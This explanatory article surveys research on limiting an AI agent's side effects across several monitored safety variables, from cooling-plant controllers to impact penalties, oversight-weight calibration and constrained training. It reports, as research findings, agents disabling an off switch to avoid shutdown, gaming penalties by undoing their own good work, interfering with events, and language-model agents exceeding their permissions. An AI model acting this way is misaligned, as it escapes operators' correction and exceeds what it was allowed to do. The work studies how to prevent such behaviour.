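# Constraining an AI agent's side effects on several monitored safety variables at once

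## An agent that moves several monitored quantities, each with a limit

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI agent causes that is not part of its task. For example, an agent that runs a building's cooling to save electricity also changes temperatures, water flows and pressures. The building's operators monitor many of these quantities because equipment fails or occupants suffer when one goes too high or too low, and each quantity usually has its own limit. Keeping to one limit is often easy, but keeping to all of them is harder because the agent's actions seldom change only one quantity. A command that brings a temperature back into range may push a pressure out of range.

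Research on the problem draws on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and on control engineering, the older discipline of keeping machines within their operating ranges. Much of the vocabulary comes from control engineering. Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, should also adopt control engineering's formal methods.

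### States, actions and limits

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and then acts on them. It observes the state, which is often a long list of numbers. Its action may be another list of numbers or a choice from a set of options. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The reward is a number that scores each step, and learning means adjusting the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Many agents also have a model, which here means something that predicts what an action will do before the agent takes it.

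*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google, DeepMind and Trane, a provider of building management systems, put an agent in charge of the plants that chill water for a university campus and for a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The state was 50 sensor readings, recorded every five minutes. Each action set 12 values, including each chiller's target water temperature (between 40 and 52 °F), the flow through one set of pumps, and the pressure difference that drives chilled water round the building. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant had used in those five minutes. For three months at each site, the agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

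That reward contains nothing about comfort or the health of the machinery, which the limits covered. A monitored variable is a measured quantity that matters for safety and that the agent's actions can change. Its limit is the value it must not pass, and some variables have both an upper and a lower limit. Headroom is the distance between the variable's present value and its limit. At one point the supply water in the Trane trials had an upper limit of 45 °F, so with the water at 43 °F the headroom was 2 degrees. Headroom changes over time, and every action uses some of it up or gives some back.

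### An objective that names one task

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known explanation of why an agent needs such limits. It describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer and knocking it over doesn't reduce the reward. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list and penalise every possible disruption.

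Amodei and colleagues write that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the other aspects. An agent maximising that objective may then cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on its task. The designer should have specified something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

They argue that disruption will be bad on average, because the present state of affairs already reflects, at least partly, what people want, and a change nobody asked for is more likely to make things worse than better. They allow for exceptions, since an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They also expect side effects to be similar across very different tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. If so, a method that controls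 side effects on one task may carry over to others.

When safety variables are monitored, someone has already listed the side effects to avoid. Engineers at a cooling plant, for example, know which temperatures and pressures matter and roughly where each becomes dangerous. The list alone does not solve the problem, because keeping one variable within its limit often pushes another past its own. This difficulty is absent from the vase problem, where the robot can walk around the vase without getting any closer to the socket.

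### Plants, robots and office software

Amodei and colleagues expected the danger to grow with autonomy, because a system that only makes recommendations has limited room to do harm, while one that directly controls an industrial process can do harm that people cannot always correct or oversee. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended data-centre cooling settings to human operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 the system's successor was setting the controls itself. Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the one expected to use the least energy while meeting a list of safety constraints. The local control system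 then checked that choice against its own constraints. Gamble and Gao report an average energy saving of around 30%, and say they deliberately kept the system to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings.

Learned control of cooling has since spread beyond Google. Cooling takes around 30–40% of the energy in a typical data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In 2,000 hours of experiments in a production data centre, Zhan and colleagues saved 14–21% of the cooling energy and reported no violation of safety or operational constraints. That is a good record for one site, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will always stay within its limits.

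Robots and vehicles raise the same problem. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) lists a robot's joint angles and torques and an autonomous vehicle's distance from obstacles alongside a data centre's temperatures and pressures. It calls all of these "safety signals", another name for monitored variables.

Software agents are language models with access to tools such as email, calendars and databases. They move records, messages and money, and one action can also reach further than the request. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, includes one in which a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage while a linked ticket sits in an internal system. An agent that answers the email and also comments on the ticket has done more than the user asked. According to the paper, ordinary office work becomes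 coupled through recurring meetings, email threads, outside recipients and records that refer to one another across tools. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 language models and found that even without an attack, agents can exceed their permissions while pursuing a user's ordinary goals. One difference that matters for the mathematics is that a controller can turn a pump down by a tenth, while an agent must either send an email or not send it.

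### A server hall with two commands

An invented server hall is small enough to work out by hand. The agent that cools it has two commands. It can lower the power of the chiller by an amount $a_1$, and it can raise the speed of the pump by an amount $a_2$. The operators monitor two variables, the temperature of the hall and the pressure in the water loop, and each has an upper limit. The agent's actions change them as follows:

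$$\text{change in temperature} = a_1$$

$$\text{change in pressure} = -a_1 + a_2$$

Less chiller power therefore makes the hall warmer and also lowers the pressure, while a faster pump raises the pressure and leaves the temperature alone. The units are arbitrary and the numbers describe no real plant. (In a real one, a faster pump would normally affect the temperature too.)

The same information fits into a table of numbers, the effects matrix, with one row for each monitored variable and one column for each command:

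$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are $(1, 0)$ for temperature and $(-1, 1)$ for pressure. An action's effect on a variable is the sum of each entry in that variable's row multiplied by the matching command. Each column shows which variables one command moves. Both entries in the first column are nonzero, so the chiller command moves both variables. This is called coupling, which means that one action moves more than one monitored variable.

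Correcting an action to satisfy one limit can violate another. Suppose the headroom is 1 for temperature and 0.5 for pressure, and the agent proposes $(2, 2)$, which lowers the chiller by 2 and raises the pump by 2. The temperature would rise by 2, twice its headroom, while the pressure would change by $-2 + 2 = 0$, within its limit. Only the chiller command affects temperature, so the obvious correction is to cut $a_1$ from 2 to 1 and leave the pump command unchanged. The temperature then rises by exactly 1, reaching its limit. But the pressure now changes by $-1 + 2 = 1$, twice its headroom.

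| Action $(a_1, a_2)$ | Change in temperature (headroom 1) | Change in pressure (headroom 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the proposal | 2, over the limit | 0, within the limit |
| (1, 2), chiller command cut | 1, at the limit | 1, over the limit |
| (1, 1), both commands cut | 1, at the limit | 0, within the limit |

The large cut in chiller power had been holding the pressure down. Take half of it away and the pump's effect shows.

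Checking the limits one after the other does not help. If the pressure check runs first, $(2, 2)$ passes because it leaves the pressure unchanged. The temperature check then corrects the action, but the corrected action never goes back through the pressure check. Repeating the checks does not help either if each can adjust only the chiller command, $a_1$. With the pump command fixed at 2, the temperature limit requires $a_1$ to be at most 1 and the pressure limit requires it to be at least 1.5, so no value satisfies both. Separate correctors for the two limits would keep switching the chiller command between 1 and 1.5.

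Even so, the two limits are compatible, meaning that at least one available action satisfies both. The action in the last line of the table, $(1, 1)$, does so by warming the hall by 1 and leaving the pressure unchanged. Finding it required changing the pump command to correct a breach of the temperature limit, even though the pump command has no effect on the temperature. Looking at one row of the matrix at a time gives no reason to make that change.

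### The general form, and real plants

With any number of variables and commands the requirement has the same shape. Write $a$ for the list of commands and $h$ for the list of headrooms. An action is acceptable when

$$E a \le h$$

holds in every row at once. A lower limit fits the same form with its signs reversed. If the loop pressure also had a minimum, the matrix would gain a third row, $(1, -1)$, and the list $h$ would gain the distance down to that minimum.

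Engineers can learn the matrix from data. Dalal and colleagues predict the next value of each safety signal as its present value plus a weighted sum of the commands. A small neural network computes the weights from the state and is trained to minimize the squared prediction errors on recorded steps. For each simulated task, the records came from 1,000 runs of random actions. The weights for each signal form one row of the effects matrix, so the matrix changes with the state. The linear form is an approximation that suits physical systems whose quantities change smoothly and whose actions take effect within one or a few steps. Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to such systems and use the matrix to correct unsafe actions before the agent carries them out.

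Google's server floors closely resemble the invented hall. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller there that set fan speeds and water flow to regulate, among other things, the air temperature in the aisles and a difference in air pressure. It too used a linear model, learned through cautious random exploration with little or no prior knowledge of the building.

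The strength of the coupling varies within a single plant. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) is a test environment built from a detailed simulation of the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Agents set the coolant temperature, the pump flow and the valves that divide the coolant among groups of servers in a cabinet. The valve openings must add up to 1, so giving one hot group a larger share leaves a smaller share for its neighbours, which warm up unless the pump flow or coolant temperature is changed to compensate. The coupling between cabinets is much weaker, and Naug and colleagues treat groups in different cabinets as nearly independent. In an effects matrix for the whole machine, most entries would be close to zero, with a dense block for each cabinet along the diagonal. This structure simplifies computation, because the variables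 within a block must be handled jointly but each block can be handled almost separately.

In the Trane trials, Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on the commands and 24 on the sensor readings. Facility managers could quickly recognize a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance, so compiling the list took long discussions. Some of the limits turned out to conflict. At certain moments the agent discarded every action because each would have broken a limit, and control went back to the rule-based system. The engineers then had to work out which limits clashed and which of them the plant really needed. No correction method can satisfy incompatible limits, so somebody has to change a limit, add a command or accept a breach.

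In the invented hall, the inequality is sufficient because its matrix is exact by assumption. Anywhere else, three problems remain. The first is filling in the matrix, which requires deciding what counts as an effect of the agent by choosing a baseline, the course of events to compare with what the agent did. The second is enforcing all the rows jointly, during training or when the agent acts, without giving up more task performance than the limits require. The third is coping with a poor model. Heat exchangers foul and sensors drift, so numbers that were right in spring are wrong by autumn, and the matrix has no row for a variable that nobody thought to monitor.

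## What counts as a side effect, and whether to limit a total or each variable

The temperature in the invented server hall might rise or fall regardless of what the agent does, so the effects matrix records only the difference between giving a command and leaving both settings alone, which is the baseline. A different baseline makes the agent responsible for different effects and can change what the agent does.

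Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide a penalty for side effects into two design choices, a baseline and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation between them, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the deviation counts. Krakovna and colleagues tested different baselines and deviation measures in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares.

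### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. This starting state works well as a baseline if only the agent changes the world. If other people and processes change it too, the agent is also penalised for their changes, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In one of their gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Eating the sushi is irreversible. With the starting state as baseline, two of the three deviation measures led the agent to take the dish off the belt, for a score of 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it mostly left the dish alone. In a server hall, the same baseline would give the agent a reason to undo a temperature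 change that the operators had made on purpose.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the strictest version, a world in which the AI never turned on. To give this world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The customer would have eaten the sushi without the agent, so this baseline gives the agent no reason to take it.

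But the inaction baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to the end and break it. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent receives a penalty at every step while the vase survives. It can stop this by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt, and it did so with several of the penalties. The entry *low impact*, written for the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the world's death rate where it was.

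Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency*. This baseline is recomputed at every step as the state that would have followed if the agent had behaved as it did until the previous step and then done nothing. The agent is penalized for each action once, when it acts, and undoing the action later does not cancel the penalty. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, no penalty with this baseline produced interference or offsetting.

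A step-by-step comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes its fall. In a similar case from Turner and colleagues, operators will shut the agent down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the penalty measures changes in the agent's ability to stay on. Suppose staying on is worth 1 per step, with each later step worth 0.996 times the one before (the discount they use in their experiments). Disabling the switch now is then worth 250, and doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although staying on and being off differ by 250. The remedy is to simulate what follows from acting and from doing nothing now, with the agent doing nothing afterward in both cases, and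 compare the results further into the future. This requires a good model of the world, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one.

It also requires a definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. A cooling agent has the same problem if doing nothing means switching the chillers off, because almost any warming looks harmless compared with a hall that has no cooling. More useful definitions are holding the present settings or handing control to a backup, such as the rule-based controller in the Trane trials. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference point that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision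 to a human.

A backup can also distort the comparison. As *low impact* points out, when two AIs share a task and either would finish it alone if the other stopped, each can calculate that its own work makes almost no difference, even though together they may change a great deal.

### Limits on the level and limits on the contribution

A limit can apply to a variable's level or to the agent's contribution to it. The limits in the server hall apply to levels, since a server overheats at the same temperature whatever caused the heat. A heat wave could therefore push the hall over its temperature limit even if the agent contributed nothing.

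Suppose the hot weather has brought the hall to its temperature limit and will warm it by another 1 in the next step if the agent leaves its commands alone. The headroom is now 0 for temperature and still 0.5 for pressure. Write $w$ for the list of changes that will happen anyway, here $(1, 0)$. The level limits then require

$$w + E a \le h$$

The temperature row gives $1 + a_1 \le 0$, so the agent must raise chiller power by at least 1. Because of the coupling, that raises the pressure by 1, twice its headroom, so the agent must also slow the pump by at least 0.5. The smallest sufficient action is $(-1, -0.5)$.

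A contribution limit covers only what the agent itself adds to each variable, so it leaves out $w$. If $c$ lists the allowed additions, the requirement is $E a \le c$. With allowances of 1 for temperature and 0.5 for pressure, an agent complies if it does nothing while the hall overheats, and it still complies if it cuts chiller power by 1, which makes the hall overheat faster. The limit is looser still with the stepwise baseline, because an agent that may add 1 at every step can add 10 in ten steps.

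Level limits also have a drawback. An agent responsible for the temperature, whatever its cause, has a reason to counteract the weather, which the operators want. It also has a reason to keep technicians from opening the door, which the operators may not want, as in the sushi problem. For software agents, a contribution limit often fits better. For example, if other people's mail has nearly filled a shared mailbox, nobody wants the agent that schedules meetings to start deleting messages. Designers can also combine the two limits, for example by requiring the agent to keep the temperature below its limit while capping how far it may move the pressure in doing so.

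### One number for all effects

Much of the research on side effects has tried to avoid lists of limits by using a single number for how much an agent disturbs the world. Designers would then not have to anticipate each specific harm, such as a broken vase.

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the objective

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ is a weight. They want $u$ to have a maximum that the AI can come close to without much difficulty, so that no enormous gain on the task can pay for an enormous impact. To measure impact they describe the world by millions or billions of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody needs to protect these quantities for their own sake. They serve as tripwires, so varied that an AI could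 hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them.

Worlds with the same values on every variable belong to one cell. In one version of the measure, $R$ is the largest difference, over all cells, between the cell's probability if the AI is on and its probability if the AI is off. Armstrong and Levinstein picture the variables as a box in a space of very many dimensions, with the AI manoeuvring inside it. That picture resembles a separate limit on every variable, whereas $R$ measures changes in the probabilities of whole cells. In the server hall each command has only one possible outcome, so $R$ is 0 if both variables stay in their baseline cell and 1 if either leaves it. A hall that warms by 50 degrees gets the same score as one that warms just enough to cross into the next cell. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as one possibility and suggest that softer versions could also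 work.

Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, looks at what the agent can still bring about. The reachability $R(s; x)$ of state $x$ from state $s$ is 1 if the agent is already in $x$, less the longer it would take to get there, and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation from the baseline $s'$ is

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

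This is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $S$. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to one particular state, so they penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two approaches using a box that blocks the agent's path. Pushing the box into a corner is quick but permanent, while pushing it aside takes slightly longer and does less harm. With relative reachability, the agent pushed the box aside, because a box in a corner puts more states out of reach. With the simpler check, it pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. However, the exact calculation of relative reachability compares all pairs of states, so it works only in very small worlds.

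Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, tracks goals instead of states. The designer supplies $n$ auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and the agent estimates how well it could pursue each one. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli use in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a follow-up from 2020, the agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

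$R$ is the reward for the task. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. The penalty is the average change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

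The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in one gridworld. They attribute this to overlap between the abilities that different goals require. A broken machine, for example, makes almost every goal involving a factory harder to achieve, including the goal the designers should have specified. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

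The penalty counts gains as well as losses. If only losses counted, an agent facing shutdown could hide from its operators without a penalty, because staying on leaves it more able to pursue its goals than being off. In a test with an off switch and the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that penalizing only losses let the agent disable the switch, while penalizing any change prevented this. They also note that penalizing all change discourages improvements.

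### The SafeLife tests

SafeLife, a test environment that Wainwright and Eckersley built in 2019, is a much larger world. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green patterns stand in the way but don't affect the task reward. The side-effect score measures the difference between where the green cells are at the end of a run and where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern adds about 4 to this score.

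Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single auxiliary goal. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. They compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm on the task reward alone.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
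|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Building, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing red cells | about equal | about 75% |

The penalty unexpectedly raised the reward in two tasks, and the researchers speculate that it also helped the agent learn. The size of the benefit is uncertain, however. In another set of runs on the easiest building task, the agent kept 98% of the reward but also just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the table.

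A penalty for every difference from the starting state reduced side effects in the three tasks where little moves by itself, but it usually lowered the agent's reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent usually earned no reward with this penalty.

A heavier penalty weight reduced side effects by making the agent do less. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99 and the reward from 30.9 to 12.1. At a weight of 5, both were zero because the agent had stopped moving. Using four auxiliary goals instead of one worsened both results, giving a side-effect score of 3.77 and a reward of 9.6. In the earlier gridworlds, adding goals had reduced side effects, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli had no firm explanation for the reversal.

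*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that methods of this kind protect the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people it affects. For example, a cooling agent that can easily restart its plant loses little by shutting it down, but the people who depend on the servers may lose a day's work.

Language-model agents have shown the same trade-off between safety and usefulness. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another, including favours that harm an absent team. When the experimenters penalised harmful favours, the harm rate among favours designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

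### Every act touches everything

*low impact* explains why a count of the variables an agent affects, the simplest single number, cannot work as a measure of side effects. Every physical act has some minute influence on everything it can reach, so a sufficiently detailed model shows every action affecting every variable. All actions then receive the same maximum penalty, and the penalty no longer affects the choice between them. The entry adds that this failure could stay hidden during training, because an AI with a crude model of the world recognizes only a few of its effects, and the count seems to work until the AI learns enough physics.

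Measuring the size of each change helps, but chaotic systems remain a problem. Any movement by the agent creates tiny differences that grow until the weather a year later is entirely different. The agent then has no reason to avoid causing a particular storm, because it changes all of the weather anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein respond by counting only changes that someone could predict. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a close election because of what he ate. They would not count the election result as a high impact, since any small event could have caused it.

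The objection is much weaker against limits on chosen variables. If a command moves the pressure by 0.0001, it uses 0.0001 of the headroom, and the limit determines whether that matters. Variables without a limit are not counted. A penalty that adds up changes in billions of variables, however, can be large even if each change is negligible.

### What a total hides

Any penalty that adds or averages changes can be the same for a large change in one variable as for small changes in several. Suppose that temperature and pressure in the server hall each have a headroom of 2. The action $(3, 3)$ changes temperature and pressure by $(3, 0)$, and the action $(1.5, 3)$ changes them by $(1.5, 1.5)$. Both changes total 3, but only the second action keeps each variable within its limit. The two actions treat the pump identically, but $(3, 3)$ cuts chiller power by twice as much and saves more electricity.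 An agent that is penalized on the total and is trying to save energy will therefore choose $(3, 3)$, which overheats the hall.

Averages over auxiliary goals behave the same way. If an action destroys the agent's ability to pursue one goal in thirty and leaves the others untouched, the average falls by only a thirtieth of that loss.

A tight enough cap on the total keeps every variable within its own limit, but it also excludes many combinations that the separate limits permit. Suppose two variables may each change by between 0 and 2. Capping the total at 2 prevents every breach, but it excludes half of the permitted combinations, including $(1.5, 1.5)$. With $n$ variables that have equal limits, a cap equal to that limit leaves $1/n!$ of the permitted combinations, which for ten variables is less than one in three million.

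Adding also requires an exchange rate. Temperature and pressure have no common unit, so someone has to decide how many degrees of change are as bad as a change of one bar. Dividing each change by its headroom removes the units, but the agent can still trade one variable for another. Language models appear to apply their own exchange rates. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether models driving a harvesting machine will give something up to avoid killing animals, and every model it tested ran over wild animals more often than farm animals.

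Capping the largest change instead of the sum solves this part of the problem. If the agent divides each change by its variable's headroom and keeps the largest result at or below 1, it respects every limit. But this is equivalent to checking each limit separately, so someone still has to set a limit for every variable.

Listing the variables to limit takes judgement that the single-number measures were meant to avoid. The work was slow even at the two Trane sites, and nobody could compile a complete list for an agent that works in many different places. Limits are also rigid. A reward for making an omelette can outweigh a penalty for breaking eggs, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent under an absolute rule against irreversible changes can never make the omelette. Someone also still has to choose the costs and bounds for a constrained Markov decision process, in which the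 agent maximises reward while keeping expected costs below set bounds. Separate limits give much stronger protection than a total when engineers can name the dangerous variables, while a general penalty is more useful for variables they could not name.

### Target ranges and soft totals

Many monitored variables can cause harm when they are too high or too low. A server hall can be too hot, or cold enough for moisture to condense on the machines. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) tests agents on objectives of this kind, an idea borrowed from biology. On a small grid, the agent needs to keep its food level within a range and loses points for too little or too much. Other tests add water, since eating cannot make up for thirst, and gold, which has no upper limit.

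The November 2025 version reports results for three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C). Each was tested in three configurations, with 100 trials of about a million training steps per configuration. When food simply earned points, DQN scored about 19.9, as good as a set of handwritten rules. When the food level had a target range, no learned agent did noticeably better than one acting at random, at least when the layout changed between episodes.

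| Test, with changing layouts | Random actions | Learned agents | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food with a target range | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Food and water with target ranges | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | 16.12 |

The handwritten rules show that the tests are solvable. On a fixed layout, the best learned agent improved to −72.91 on food alone, still far below the rules' score. Pihlakas also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, which scored −92.75 on food and −185.50 on food and water. The budget allowed only one trial per test, so these scores are weak evidence about that model and no evidence about current ones.

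Pihlakas suggests treating many safety objectives as soft constraints, which an agent may trade against other things up to a point, with a penalty that rises exponentially with the deviation. He had developed a related scoring rule with Smith and Klassert in a 2023 paper, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. A maximin rule chooses the option whose worst result is best. The soft version transforms each result before adding them up, so a large loss on one objective counts for more than the same total loss spread over several.

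For example, an exponential penalty of $e^x - 1$ for a change of $x$ gives changes of $(3, 0)$ a total penalty of 19.1 and changes of $(1.5, 1.5)$ a total of 7.0, so the agent no longer treats them as equal. The penalty still doesn't enforce a limit, because changes of $(2.05, 0)$ break the limit of 2 on temperature but receive a penalty of 6.8, slightly less than $(1.5, 1.5)$. A steeper penalty leaves fewer such cases, but only an absolute limit rules them all out.

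### Tuning the penalty to a target rate

Someone must set a weight for each of these penalties. In SafeLife, a small weight left most of the side effects in place on some tasks, and a large one stopped the agent from moving. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) propose adjusting the weight while the agent works. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, builds on attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers. An overseer can be anything that scores each possible action, such as a smaller language model or a simple safety check.

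The designer first names a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing or the safest option available. Each overseer $q_i$ then scores the baseline and every alternative, and the penalty adds up the differences:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \big|$$

The agent chooses the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t \Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each step it learns the loss $\ell_t$, which in the simplest case is 1 if the outcome was bad and 0 if it was not, and the weight changes:

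$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will accept, and $\eta$ scales each adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a bad outcome raises the weight by 0.09 and a good one lowers it by 0.01. Nine good outcomes cancel one bad one, so the weight holds steady when a tenth of outcomes are bad.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss falls to $\alpha$ or below in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. The proof assumes that the baseline action is always safe and that every other action gets some penalty, so that a large enough weight forces the agent back to the baseline. After $T$ steps the average may still exceed $\alpha$ by as much as

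$$\frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is the weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1, $\lambda_0$ is 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the excess after 100 steps can be 0.11. A target of 5% then guarantees no more than 16%.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the ethical violations of each option, and the option with the fewest served as the baseline. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent paid nothing when it had no clean choice. On one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, Overman and Bayati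 report these averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the violation rate was well below the unsupervised agent's, with no measurable loss of reward. A 5% target reduced reward by more than a quarter. A language model counted the violations, so the rates are only as reliable as its judgement. In a separate test on software repair tasks, the rate of bad outcomes again stayed close to the target, and the agent solved more tasks as the target rose.

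The penalty is a sum, which is a weakness for an operator with several limits, because one overseer whose score moves by 3 adds as much as two whose scores move by 1.5 each. The target is also a single rate for all kinds of bad outcome, so a cooling agent with a 5% target could meet it even if every bad outcome were a breach of the pressure limit. The penalty counts differences in either direction, so it also discourages actions that the overseers consider safer than the baseline. Overman and Bayati say that a long-run rate is a poor fit for very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions separately for those.

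## Training a policy under several limits

Designers who want a separate target for each monitored variable, instead of the single rate in Calibrated Collective Oversight, can train the agent in a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent receives a reward and one cost for each limit. In the server hall, the temperature cost could be 1 at each step when the hall is above its temperature limit and 0 otherwise, and the pressure cost could work the same way.

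With $K$ costs, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, K$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is policy $\pi$'s average total reward per episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the average total of cost $i$ per episode, and $d_i$ is the cost limit. Many versions give later rewards and costs less weight. A cost limit of 25 means the operators accept an average of up to 25 steps per episode with the hall above its temperature limit.

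### A multiplier for each limit

The Lagrangian method gives each cost limit a weight $\lambda_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy to maximise

$$J_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i \big( J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i \big)$$

A multiplier is a price: it sets how much reward the agent must gain to make one more unit of cost worthwhile. Training alternates between improving the policy at the present prices and changing the prices:

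$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \alpha\,(J_{c_i} - d_i)\big)$$

Each multiplier rises when its cost is above the limit and falls when its cost is below it. Suppose the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1 and both cost limits are 25. If the temperature cost is 30 and its multiplier is 0.5, the new multiplier is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.0$. If the pressure cost is 22 and its multiplier is 0.2, the sum is $0.2 - 0.1 \times 3 = -0.1$. The rule replaces this with 0, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for causing excess pressure.

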